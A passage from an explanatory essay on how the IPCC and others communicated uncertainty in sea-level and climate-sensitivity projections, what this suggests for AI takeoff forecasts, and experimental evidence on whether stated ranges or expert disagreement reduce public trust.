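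American state and city panels tried other formats in the following years. California and New York City added a high-end scenario to their tables without giving it a probability. Maryland's panel first put projections from an ice-cliff model in a table, then moved them into the text because some of its authors feared that readers would trust them as much as the better-supported figures. New Jersey's panel combined several distributions into p-boxes but published only the resulting numbers, without a drawing.

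### How to construct a p-box

A p-box shows rival probability distributions together, so no one has to choose between them. Suppose two models, A and B, forecast sea-level rise by 2100, and only model B includes ice-cliff collapse.

The box is drawn from the percentiles of the two models' forecasts. The 83rd percentile, for example, is the level that a model gives an 83% chance of staying below. The lower of the two values at each percentile is plotted on one edge of the box and the higher on the other, and the points along each edge are joined.

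| Percentile | Model A | Model B | Lower edge | Upper edge | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 0.40 m | 0.35 m | 0.35 m | 0.40 m | 0.05 m |
| 17th | 0.50 m | 0.55 m | 0.50 m | 0.55 m | 0.05 m |
| 50th | 0.65 m | 0.90 m | 0.65 m | 0.90 m | 0.25 m |
| 83rd | 0.80 m | 1.40 m | 0.80 m | 1.40 m | 0.60 m |
| 95th | 0.90 m | 1.90 m | 0.90 m | 1.90 m | 1.00 m |

The shared likely range runs from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd percentile, here 0.50 to 1.40 metres. Model A gives about an 83% chance of a rise within that range, because it puts 17% below 0.50 metres and almost nothing above 1.40. Model B gives about 69%, with 17% above the range and roughly 14% below it. Someone who trusts either model can therefore agree that the chance is at least 66%, which is what the IPCC means by "likely".

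The box can also show the chance of exceeding a particular level. Model A gives a 5% chance of a rise above 0.90 metres and model B gives 50%, so the box gives a range of 5–50%.

The width of the box shows how much the models' forecasts differ. In this example, they are nearly the same at the low end and a metre apart at the 95th percentile. The width doesn't show how uncertain each model's forecast is. If B were the only model, the box would shrink to a single line, even though B's forecast runs from 0.35 metres at the 5th percentile to 1.90 at the 95th.

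A p-box doesn't show which model deserves more trust, and its middle isn't a best estimate. A forecaster who weights the two models equally would put the chance of a rise above 0.90 metres at 27.5%, but the equal weighting would be her own judgment. Someone who thinks ice-cliff collapse is very unlikely would put the chance closer to 5%.

The box also reflects only the models included in it. Adding a third model can widen the box or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it. Dropping model B would narrow the box, even though nobody had learned anything about Antarctica. A narrow box may therefore mean that the modellers understand the ice well, or that they all left out the same process.

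### The two levels of confidence in 2021

A 2019 special report removed one source of confusion by defining "likely range" as exactly the 17th to 83rd percentiles. It also advised people planning critical infrastructure to consider outcomes above that range.

The 2021 report estimated sea-level rise using four sources for the ice sheets: two projects that each combined results from many ice-sheet models, a single model with ice-cliff collapse, and a study in which specialists gave their own estimates. It presented the results as two sets of p-boxes. It assigned medium confidence to the set based only on the two multi-model projects, and low confidence to a wider set that also included the ice-cliff model and the specialists' estimates.

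Climate assessments gave likely ranges only for the medium-confidence projections. For the low-confidence ones, they published the 17th to 83rd percentiles but assigned no likelihood to that range. Under very high emissions, the 95th percentile for 2100 was 1.6 metres in the medium-confidence projection and 2.4 metres in the low-confidence one, according to Lipscomb and colleagues. For 2150, the 83rd percentile was 1.9 metres in the medium-confidence projection and 4.8 metres in the low-confidence one.

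This time the main table gave the low-confidence figures their own column beside the others, and the chapter's graphs included them too. In the summary for policymakers, a dashed line labelled "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" rose well above the shaded likely ranges. A storyline describes a chain of physical events, here strong warming followed by the early break-up of ice shelves, both kinds of runaway retreat in Antarctica and faster ice loss in Greenland. RealClimate (2021), in a post by a co-author of one of the expert surveys the IPCC used, welcomed the addition and pointed out that this extra uncertainty is only towards higher seas.

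The label "low-likelihood" is less clear than the layout, because the IPCC applies it to any outcome whose probability is "low or not well known". Kopp and colleagues explain that "not well known" is the important part for ice sheets. A reader who sees only the label would naturally think that scientists had worked out a probability and found it small. The word "unlikely" in the 1990 report had given the same impression.

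The authors showed both how high the sea might be in a given year and when it might pass certain levels, such as 0.5 or 1 metre. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) describes the timing as often more useful to people designing flood defences in stages. For the lower levels, it also makes clear that the main uncertainty is when the sea will reach them, not whether it will.

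For 2300 under very high emissions, the ice-cliff model projects 9.5–16.2 metres of sea-level rise, and the other methods project 1.7–6.3 metres. Readers learn more from seeing these ranges separately than from a single band of 1.7–16.2 metres, which would include values such as 8 metres that lie outside both ranges.

### Later research on ice cliffs

Ice-cliff collapse entered the debate over sea-level forecasts mainly through a 2016 study by DeConto and Pollard, which projected that Antarctica alone could add more than a metre to sea levels by 2100. In 2021 DeConto and his colleagues changed how their model treated the atmosphere. Ice shelves in the model then broke up later, and the projection under high emissions fell to about 0.35 metres.

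In *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable to marine ice cliff instability ...* (2024), Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues then tested the idea on Thwaites Glacier with three other ice-sheet models. DeConto and Pollard had assumed that cliffs start to fail at 80 metres above sea level. Morlighem and colleagues used a newer rule, based on detailed simulations of breaking ice, in which failure starts at 135 metres but speeds up rapidly as cliffs get taller.

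They removed the whole ice shelf at once and ran each model for 100 years. The front of the glacier hardly moved. In a second experiment, they first forced the grounding line back for 50 years into the deep basin behind it, which exposed taller cliffs, then removed the ice shelf again. The front retreated slightly, then stopped. Without the shelf, the glacier flowed faster, so new ice replaced the ice that broke off. The faster flow also thinned the ice near the front by 100 metres a year or more, which lowered the cliff. Cliffs would have had to shed ice 25 times faster to start an unstoppable retreat.

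All three models used the same rule for when cliffs fail, so their agreement is less reassuring than it sounds. Morlighem and colleagues acknowledge that the rule probably makes cliffs too stable, though they chose its most pessimistic settings. Sun and Gudmundsson (2026), in *The potential of Marine Ice Cliff Instability for Amundsen Sea glaciers revisited*, addressed this by testing the original 80-metre rule at high resolution. Tall, fast-flowing fronts retreated at first, but the ice soon deformed and the cliffs lost height. In slower regions where cliffs already exceed 80 metres, the rule predicted a retreat that nobody has observed. This is good evidence against the original rule, although the two studies aren't fully independent because Gudmundsson worked on both.

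Neither result means West Antarctica is safe. Morlighem and colleagues stress that the slower runaway at the grounding line could still unfold over several centuries. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study identifies sequence of critical thresholds for Antarctic ice basins* (2026) reports that today's warming may already have committed about 40% of West Antarctica's ice to long-term loss. In *From short-term uncertainties to long-term certainties ...*, two models calibrated against past observations still projected between 0.73 and 5.95 metres of sea-level rise from Antarctica by 2300 under very high emissions.

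Experts also still disagree about how much the sea could rise this century. In a 2022 study that Lipscomb and colleagues cite, van de Wal and co-authors found no physically plausible way for the sea to rise more than about 1.55 metres by 2100, even with 5 °C of warming. The International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) describes an April 2026 paper warning that models may underestimate the pace of the rise and calling on the IPCC to keep showing extreme levels in its next assessment.

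The 2021 format works fairly well when scientific opinion changes. If scientists eventually reject rapid cliff collapse, the low-confidence figures will fall, but planners who relied on the medium-confidence figures will have little to revise.

### How users received the 2021 format

Kopp and colleagues proposed judging the new format by whether later regional assessments state the probability of the likely range correctly and consider outcomes well above it. No one appears to have checked this systematically. *Communicating projection uncertainty and ambiguity in sea-level assessment* (2022), a preprint on the same history, describes research on how well such formats work as "limited and not systematic". The evidence since then is a few cases, most from Lipscomb and colleagues.

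New Zealand's planners used the two levels much as the IPCC intended. Their 2024 guidance took its high-end scenario, 1.1 metres by 2100, from the medium-confidence projections. It kept the low-confidence ones for further checks on long-lived coastal developments and on plans to move communities inland. But New Zealand already had a flexible planning method and a high-end scenario of 1.05 metres in 2017, so its planners might have done as well without the new format.

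In the United States, a 2022 federal report recombined the two levels that the IPCC had separated. It lowered the highest scenario for 2100 from 2.5 to 2.0 metres, partly because of the IPCC's new assessment. But its scenarios of 1.5 and 2.0 metres both included poorly understood ice-sheet processes, and the report didn't show how much these contributed. Lipscomb and colleagues argue that planners needed the IPCC's clear separation.

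They also warn of the opposite danger, that planners will treat a speculative figure as settled if its caveat is lost. California's high-end projection was 1.4 metres in 2013, rose to 3.1 metres in 2018 under the influence of the 2016 ice-cliff study, and fell to 2.0 metres in 2024. The 2018 figure was for San Francisco and included local effects, but Lipscomb and colleagues blame most of the swing on the state's use of low-confidence science. They would use such figures for contingency plans, such as leaving room to raise a levee later, but not to decide what to build now.

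Some descriptions of the 2021 graph misstate what it shows. Carbon Brief calls the dashed line an unlikely "worst-case scenario", but the line follows the 83rd percentile of the low-confidence box, so at least one of the distributions behind that box gives a 17% chance of a higher rise. In *New Study Unveils the Human and Scientific Dimensions of IPCC Sea Level Rise Projections*, a Princeton University article about how the IPCC's authors designed the graph, Clase calls its main projections "high-confidence", although the IPCC gave them medium confidence. Both articles were by or about specialists, so ordinary readers probably make similar mistakes.

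Another complaint, which Horton and Grandey report in *Sea-level rise*, is that planners given two sets of projections have great difficulty deciding when to use models and when to use experts' estimates. They and their colleagues merged the two into one distribution. Under high emissions, it gives a 90% chance that seas will rise between 0.5 and 1.9 metres by 2100, and a 5% chance that they will rise more than 1.9 metres.

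An engineer can use that 5% directly, unlike a low-confidence figure with no likelihood attached. But the single distribution hides a disagreement that might affect her decision. Van de Wal and his co-authors considered a rise of 1.9 metres by 2100 physically implausible under similar warming.

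## How did climate assessments decide which models and experts to rely on?

The IPCC's 2021 report kept rival sea-level projections separate because nobody could say which ice-sheet models were right. For global temperature, the IPCC had good evidence that some models overestimated warming, so it gave them less influence.

### The "hot model" problem

Before each major IPCC report, modelling centres around the world run their climate models on the same scenarios and pool the results. Researchers compare the models by their climate sensitivity, or how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed doubled. In earlier rounds, most models had a sensitivity between 2 °C and 4.5 °C, according to thinc.blog's *Tackling "Too Hot" Climate Models* (2022). In the round for the 2021 report, known as CMIP6, 10 of 55 models had a sensitivity above 5 °C.

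Other evidence pointed to a narrower range. In 2020 Sherwood and co-authors combined temperature records, traces of ancient climates and studies of physical processes. They put a 66% chance on a sensitivity of 2.6–4.1 °C and a 90% chance on 2.2–4.9 °C. The IPCC then settled on a best estimate of 3 °C and a "likely" range of 2.5–4 °C. Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022) reports that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it too.

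Making one part of a climate model more realistic doesn't guarantee a better forecast. The hot models were no cruder than the others, and Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Climate simulations* that the new generation treats ice, water and clouds in more detail than the previous one. They expect models to converge as they become more realistic, but in the meantime a single improvement can shift a model's sensitivity in ways that are often impossible to predict.

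Even the number of "too hot" models is uncertain. Calculating a model's climate sensitivity directly requires simulating a thousand years or more, so most studies estimate it from shorter runs. One correction to the usual method roughly doubles the share of models that are "too hot", to about one in three.

### Equal weights and constrained projections

Earlier IPCC reports mostly counted every model equally, a practice known as "model democracy". The models aren't independent, so if two centres use the same code for clouds, any error in it counts twice. But nobody had found a better method that worked generally, and the spread of the models' results happened to match the other evidence. According to a NASA summary of work by Hausfather and colleagues, the average of all the models had historically done better than any single model.

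To see how the hot models affect an average, suppose five models have sensitivities of 2.5, 3, 3.5, 5 and 5.5 °C.

| Method | Average sensitivity | Weight on 5 °C or more |
|---|---|---|
| Count all five equally | 3.9 °C | 40% |
| Give the two hottest a quarter of the weight of the others | 3.3 °C | 14% |
| Leave out the two hottest | 3.0 °C | 0% |

The IPCC's method was closest to the second row. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming. It then combined this average with the output of an emulator, a simple and fast model that it had tuned to the narrower range of sensitivity. The result, which the IPCC called "assessed warming", is 0.2–0.7 °C lower in 2100 than the plain average of the models, depending on the emissions scenario. This means 15–29% less warming from the late 2010s onward.

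Leaving out the hot models altogether has a drawback, as the last row shows. A sensitivity above 5 °C is improbable but possible, and the Carbon Brief article recommends using the hot models to study it. The article's only objection is that these models, which make up a fifth of the total, can make such a high sensitivity look more probable than the other evidence suggests.

A model can also match past temperatures for the wrong reasons, for example because two of its errors cancel out, and then fail in a warmer world. Any method that weights models by their past performance has this weakness. The IPCC's case was stronger than a match to the thermometer record alone, because evidence from ancient climates and the physics of individual processes also pointed to a lower sensitivity.

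### Studies that kept using the raw average

The IPCC published its assessed warming as a global yearly average, with matching estimates of sea-level rise. Anyone studying heatwaves, rainfall or a particular region had to go back to the individual models, and many researchers simply averaged them all. Hausfather and colleagues warned that much of the literature was therefore at risk of exaggerating future warming, and that findings of climate change being "worse than we thought" were often due to the hot models. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* cites a study that predicted a mass extinction in the oceans. In its high-emissions scenario, the world warmed by about 5 °C by 2100 and 18 °C by 2300. Hausfather and colleagues added that global warming remains a serious threat even without the hot models.

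One suggestion was to keep only models whose shorter-term response to carbon dioxide falls within the IPCC's likely range. This reproduces the assessed warming fairly well but discards 40% of the models, some of which may be good at projecting other things. A model's projection of drought in the American Southwest, for instance, has little to do with its sensitivity.

Their alternative is to keep every model and look at what each one shows when the world has warmed by 2 °C, whenever that happens, rather than what it shows for 2100. A hot model reaches 2 °C too early, but its picture of a world that much warmer may still be useful. Policymakers then need a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2 °C, and the method is less reliable where the speed of warming affects the outcome.

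### The charge that consensus hides extremes

The IPCC had good reasons to play down the hottest models, but critics had long accused it of playing down extremes in general. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then fixate on the published numbers. They accepted that the long chapters described the uncertainties but complained, in the extracts that Grist published, that the caveats were "often cryptic or lost entirely" in the summaries that officials read.

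Their main example was the 2007 range for sea-level rise, 18–59 centimetres, which left out faster ice flow. The range was narrower than the previous report's and had a lower upper end, even though observations had just shown that the ice-sheet models were missing something important. A reader comparing the two reports would have concluded that scientists had become more certain.

They also described how nearly all models of ozone loss had left out the same process. From 1974 scientists projected the loss by modelling reactions between gases, and most researchers discounted other kinds of reaction. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which could not be explained without the missing reactions. Oppenheimer and his co-authors wanted the IPCC to make more use of experts' own estimates where models were weak. They also suggested short reports on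 particular dangers, perhaps by competing teams, and full consensus assessments no more than once a decade.

Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the IPCC's physical science group, replied in January 2008 with Alley and three other scientists. *A closer look at the IPCC report* called the criticism misleading, rejected the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the group to understate the risk, and pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. Oppenheimer and his co-authors answered, in a reply reposted by esciencenews (2015), that readers notice the numbers in a prominent table and often ignore the qualifications. People were already quoting the 59-centimetre figure without the qualifications.

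Planners later misread the IPCC's 2013 range, which suggests that Oppenheimer was right about how people read tables. But their misreading doesn't show that pressure to agree caused the problem. The IPCC could have published the same range because it covered the part of the rise that scientists knew how to calculate.

### Erring on the side of least drama

Oppenheimer also co-wrote *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013), which proposed more broadly that scientists lean toward less alarming conclusions, a tendency it called "erring on the side of least drama". The paper compared the IPCC's forecasts with later observations. The 2001 report had projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but sea level rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006. Arctic sea ice had also shrunk faster than in any of the models behind the 2007 report.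 Temperature forecasts were more accurate, although the first report, in 1990, had predicted too much warming.

They explained the pattern by arguing that scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. Scientists may also suffer more for a false alarm than for a missed warning. In February 1992 NASA researchers warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The rest of the winter was warmer than they expected, no hole appeared, and newspapers accused them of crying wolf. A NASA spokesman said the agency would issue no more press releases until it had "a complete story to tell". In 2011 the Arctic did lose ozone on a scale comparable to some years in the Antarctic.

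Brysse and her co-authors also interviewed scientists. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that climate scientists' best guesses were often more pessimistic than the figures in IPCC reports. If he was right, scientists were publishing numbers they thought too low, which is worse than demanding strong evidence. But this was one man's impression, and several scientists who worked on the 2007 sea-level projections told the interviewers that they had made the best judgment they could with what they knew.

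The evidence for a general bias is thin. Much of it concerns sea level, where the ice-sheet models were known to be poor, and some of the reviews that Brysse and her co-authors cite use much of the same data. ConservationBytes' *Even the IPCC undersells the climate emergency* (2019) counts the IPCC's certainty terms and finds that the highest and lowest categories never reached 8% of the total. This count shows that the language was cautious, but not that it was too cautious. On the other side, the climate researcher Alexis Berg told Science Feedback that scientists have made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

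A longer test partly supports both sides. In 1996 the IPCC projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. It rose by 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. The projection was close partly because errors offset each other. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by roughly 1.

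Evidence on past climates suggests it would have been a mistake to conclude from such cases that scientists always understate the danger, and so to give the hot models extra weight. A known bias in how scientists report sea level is a poor guide to whether a particular temperature model is too warm.

### How authors used the two scales

The likelihood and confidence scales should let authors report an extreme result while showing how weak the evidence for it is, but such results often don't reach the summaries for policymakers. In three special reports from 2018 and 2019, low-certainty findings were fairly common in the chapters but almost absent from the summaries. In interviews, authors who worked on two of these reports said that space was short and that governments would ask why they were hearing about things scientists weren't confident in. The low-confidence sea-level projections of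 2021 were an exception.

The summaries of the 2007 reports contained an average of 4.3 uncertainty terms per page, and those of the two 2019 reports contained about 11. More than 90% of the terms in the 2019 summaries were confidence levels, so readers rarely saw a probability.

Authors also disagreed about how the scales fit together. Most saw a likelihood as the output of a model and confidence as their own judgment of the finding. At least one treated "very confident" and "very likely" as practically the same. Suppose that 95% of a glacier model's runs show a certain loss of ice, and that the authors consider the model only moderately reliable. Different teams could report this in at least three ways:

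- "very likely (medium confidence)", which gives the model's result and their opinion of it
- "likely", which lowers the probability to allow for the model's faults
- "medium confidence", which leaves out the probability.

The third approach is closest to the IPCC's rules, which reserve likelihoods for findings with high confidence. One team did this with its glacier projections, though an author admitted they weren't consistent. Other authors said they were short of time and training. Some added the likelihood terms only after writing the text, and "likely" in its everyday sense sometimes slipped into passages where nobody had calculated a probability.

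Governments then go through each summary sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* describes the 2021 session, where Saudi Arabia repeatedly asked for calibrated or numerical language. It objected, for example, to "unequivocally", and to "dominant" because that word wasn't on the official scale. The chapter's author thinks this was partly a way to slow the proceedings and raise doubts. Germany, by contrast, asked why the authors called one finding "virtually certain" instead of stating it as a fact. Authors expect such arguments and sometimes leave contentious findings out of the summary beforehand.

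### Guidance for the seventh assessment

The IPCC does not appear to have replaced its 2010 guidance note for the seventh assessment, which is now under way. IPCC's *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (2025) proposed a workshop on methods, partly to see whether systematic literature reviews could strengthen the treatment of uncertainty. It was planned for October 2025, before the authors first met, because changes are harder to apply once work has begun, but it took place in February 2026. Slides from the event, IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026), still base confidence on the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement.

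Participants in a workshop at the University of East Anglia suggested rewriting the uncertainty rules so that they work across disciplines. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a preprint, recommends basing confidence in findings about climate policies on systematic reviews, so that others can retrace the judgment. But by August 2026 the physical science group had already sent out its first draft for expert review, as IPCC (2026) announced in July, so any new rules would reach its authors late.

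The hot-model problem could also return. According to PINA, IPCC chair Jim Skea has said that the next round of models will cover a narrower range of emissions, but the range of temperature responses may not narrow in the same way.

### What differs for takeoff models

Climate modellers disagree about clouds, but they all start from the same laws governing heat, air and water, which physicists have tested independently. Takeoff modellers have no equivalent set of laws to start from. Some use the same economic formula to combine labour with computing power, but modellers disagree about whether it describes AI research.

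Climate modellers can also run their models on the past century and compare the results with measurements. The closest equivalent for takeoff is the AI Futures Project's filtering of its runs to fit METR's estimate. That estimate is one uncertain observation of one company, at a stage before AI has taken over the research. A model that greatly exaggerates what happens after that stage could fit the estimate as easily as a sound one. Forecasters therefore can't yet identify which takeoff models run too "hot" or too cold, as the IPCC did for climate models.

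Weighting every takeoff model equally would be no better. ronbodkin's model is adapted from the AI Futures Project's, so similar dates from the two add little evidence for either. If several more people adapted the same model, its assumptions would dominate the average even though no one had learned anything new about AI.

Takeoff forecasters have the advantage of discovering some of their errors quickly. The Tulane researchers needed three decades of satellite data to check the 1996 sea-level projection, whereas the AI Futures Project found out in under three months that its August forecast had probably been too low.

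Outsiders can check much less of the evidence about AI than about climate models, however. Hausfather and colleagues published the data needed to repeat their screening of the models, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

Some forecasters also have a stake in the answer. Erdil works for Google DeepMind, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its staff supplied estimates of their own speed-up. It is hard to guess which way this would bias them, because a company may want to seem fast to investors but slow to anyone asking whether it has crossed a safety threshold. Independent forecasters' reputations depend partly on their earlier predictions. Skeptics similarly accuse climate scientists of exaggerating to attract funding, but other people can test climate forecasts against public temperature records.

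The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed it. It treats several paths to 2030 as plausible. AI progress could slow or level off, for example if data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

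The summary presents these paths side by side without giving a probability for each. This lets readers see the extreme case, as Oppenheimer and his co-authors wanted for climate, without implying a false consensus. But a reader could take "plausible" to mean a 5% chance or a 50% chance, and an official deciding how much to spend on preparing for a fast takeoff would need to know which.

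## Does admitting uncertainty lead people to dismiss a forecast?

Scientists, officials and journalists often leave out uncertainty because they expect the public to react badly to it. According to a US National Academies report on science communication, "as a rule, people dislike uncertainty". If so, a takeoff forecaster who published an honest range would give readers an excuse to ignore her.

Readers could react badly to an admission of uncertainty in two ways. They might trust the forecaster or her figures less, a possibility psychologists have tested in dozens of experiments. Or they might trust her completely and still conclude that an uncertain danger needs no preparation. Whether the argument for that conclusion is sound doesn't depend on what the public thinks of it.

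### Ranges and verbal hedges

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) used four online experiments with 4,249 people, and a fifth on the BBC News website, to test how wording affects trust. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming since 1880. Everyone saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. One group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Another read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

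| Average rating out of seven | Figure alone | Figure with range | Figure with verbal hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the figure | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The verbal hedge lowered trust in the figure by a full point, while the range lowered it so little that chance could explain the drop. Across all four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the hedge lowered it by 0.55. About 56% of the people who saw the figure alone trusted it more than the average reader who saw a range did. For the hedge, that share was about 71%. Trust in the people behind the figure hardly changed with a range and fell by 0.21 standard deviations with a hedge.

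Some of this loss of trust is reasonable. Readers who saw the range learned that the unemployment figure was right to within 5%, while those who read "somewhat higher or lower" could imagine a much larger error.

Takeoff ranges are far wider than 5%, but readers also tolerated a wide range. The third experiment used a reported fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, the top nearly thirteen times the bottom. Trust barely changed when readers saw the central figure and the range together. It fell when they saw the range without the central figure, or when the text gave the range as "±99,000", though that format did not detectably reduce trust in the fourth experiment. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't reduce trust, but readers who saw it didn't notice any uncertainty.

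The fourth experiment used figures on migration, which divides the British public. People with negative attitudes to immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. On the BBC website, 1,531 readers answered questions about a live article on the unemployment rate. Those who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the rate more uncertain than those who saw 3.9% alone, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with COVID-19 statistics and 10,519 people. A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it didn't affect trust in the source.

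All of these figures described the present or the past. People might be more forgiving of uncertainty about the future, since they know nobody can measure it yet, or they might see less reason to listen to a forecast.

### Forecasts with and without limits

The psychologist Lauren Howe and her colleagues showed a forecast of sea-level rise to a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults. Everyone read that scientists expected the oceans to rise about 4 feet over the next hundred years. Some also read a worst case of 7 feet, and others read both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot. Giving both cases raised the share of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points compared with giving only the 4-foot figure, according to Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019).

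Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". Among people who had seen the full range, this statement eliminated the gain and left high trust 4.9 points lower than with the single figure alone. Giesbrecht reports in *Striking the Right Degree of Uncertainty for Communicating Global Warming Impacts* that the statement made no difference to people who had seen only the single figure or only the worst case.

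In her own account, *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe concludes that too much uncertainty backfires, but that may be too strong. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) reports that the full range plus the storm statement had no significant effect, so it is safer to conclude that the statement cancelled the benefit of the range.

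The storm statement also combined its admission of ignorance with a description of surges of up to 20 feet that would suddenly flood cities. Readers may have disliked the admission or suspected the scientists of trying to frighten them, and the experiment can't separate the two. A forecaster who wrote "takeoff will last between six months and ten years, and could be catastrophic in ways nobody can predict" would run both risks.

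### Advisers who sound unsure

Advisers can be uncertain about an outcome without sounding unsure of themselves. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) distinguished between the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and could earn money for being right. They received good advice, based on betting markets and worded in different ways, and rated its quality.

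*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who makes population projections for local councils, quotes the results for each wording.

| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with a confident, flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure but …" | Worse |
| "a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win" | Better |
| "about a 57% chance" | Better |
| "I am X% confident that …" | About the same |
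| "will probably win" | Worse |

When people had to choose between two advisers, more than 80% chose the one who gave an approximate chance over the one who gave a flat prediction. The blogger had expected the opposite because the planners he works for usually want a single number.

Participants rated "probably" poorly, which suggests that a forecaster who writes that SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027 may seem less competent than one who gives a number. "Likely" also means different things to different readers. But the evidence on words is mixed, because participants didn't mind advice that one result was "more likely" than another.

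Ratings don't show whether people act on advice. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested this in 12 further studies with 17,615 people. Participants made their own prediction, such as the total points in a football game, and then saw a statistical model's best guess, such as 45. Some also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. They then chose which prediction to submit for a cash bonus. In the ten sports studies, people chose the model's prediction about 3 percentage points more often when it came with a range. The difference went in that direction in nine of the ten and was statistically significant in five.

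The effect is small, but it is evidence against the fear that intervals make people dismiss a forecast. However, in some of the studies the advice was random, and adding an interval increased its persuasiveness at least as much as it did for good advice. A forecaster can therefore gain some credibility by attaching an interval to a bad forecast.

Sports fans know that games are unpredictable, and they learn the result within hours or days. The researchers could also calculate their intervals from past games. A takeoff forecaster has no past takeoffs to calculate from, so her interval may deserve less trust than the researchers' intervals, even if readers trust them equally.

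### Disagreement among experts

Readers react differently to a range than to a dispute between experts, even when both describe the same state of knowledge. Gustafson and Rice collected 48 papers, reporting 68 experiments with 38,947 participants, and sorted the uncertainty in those papers into four kinds. The takeoff sentences in the next table are invented examples.

| Kind of uncertainty | Takeoff example | Effects on belief, trust or intentions |
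|---|---|---|
| Technical | "Takeoff will last six months to four years." | Positive or none, almost without exception |
| Consensus | "Experts disagree about whether takeoff would last months or decades." | Often negative |
| Deficient | "Nobody has measured how quickly AI's research taste improves." | Mixed |
| Scientific | "Later evidence may overturn this forecast." | Mixed, with few tests |

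Gustafson and Rice list 17 papers in which disagreement had a negative effect. They write that disagreement never had a positive main effect and that ranges and probabilities never had a negative one, but their table contains an exception to each claim. In a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields, describing a disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. In experiments from 1995, ranges raised trust but made the source seem less expert. The overall pattern still holds, though many of the experiments were small, and counting papers doesn't show how large the effects were.

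"Negative" also covers some sensible reactions. In seven of the 17 papers, the only negative effect was that people felt less certain or thought the experts were less certain. That is the right reaction when experts really disagree, as they do about takeoff speed. It was a mistake in the experiments on vaccines and autism, where news reports suggested a controversy although the evidence was one-sided.

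Other papers in the review did find lower trust or weaker support for the experts' message. Gustafson and Rice suggest that people prefer vague information to conflicting information, and that readers learn from a dispute, but not from a range, that some experts reject the claim. A takeoff forecaster could keep more of her readers' trust by writing only "six months to ten years", but this would hide forecasters' disagreement about the model, which is the main reason to doubt any one forecaster.

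Agreement among experts isn't always persuasive. In one experiment, researchers told participants that between 60% and 98% of experts supported an environmental policy. Greater agreement increased support among people who already trusted scientists and reduced it among those who didn't, perhaps because they suspected collusion. People who distrust AI companies might react the same way if all the companies' researchers predicted a fast takeoff.

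### Experiments on AI forecasts

The closest experiment on AI varied the date of a forecast. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be capable of replacing workers in many professions by a different year (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that reading any of the forecasts raised concern about technological unemployment, but earlier dates generally raised it no more than later ones. None of the dates changed support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation.

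Of the forecasts for 2026, 2030 and 2060, only the one for 2060 significantly increased people's worry about losing jobs. Menon and Zhang suggest that it may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). If so, people may dismiss a forecast because its date is very early, however the forecaster words the uncertainty. But the difference in significance doesn't establish that the three dates had different effects. Americans have also seen a great deal of AI progress since March 2024, so an early date may sound less far-fetched now.

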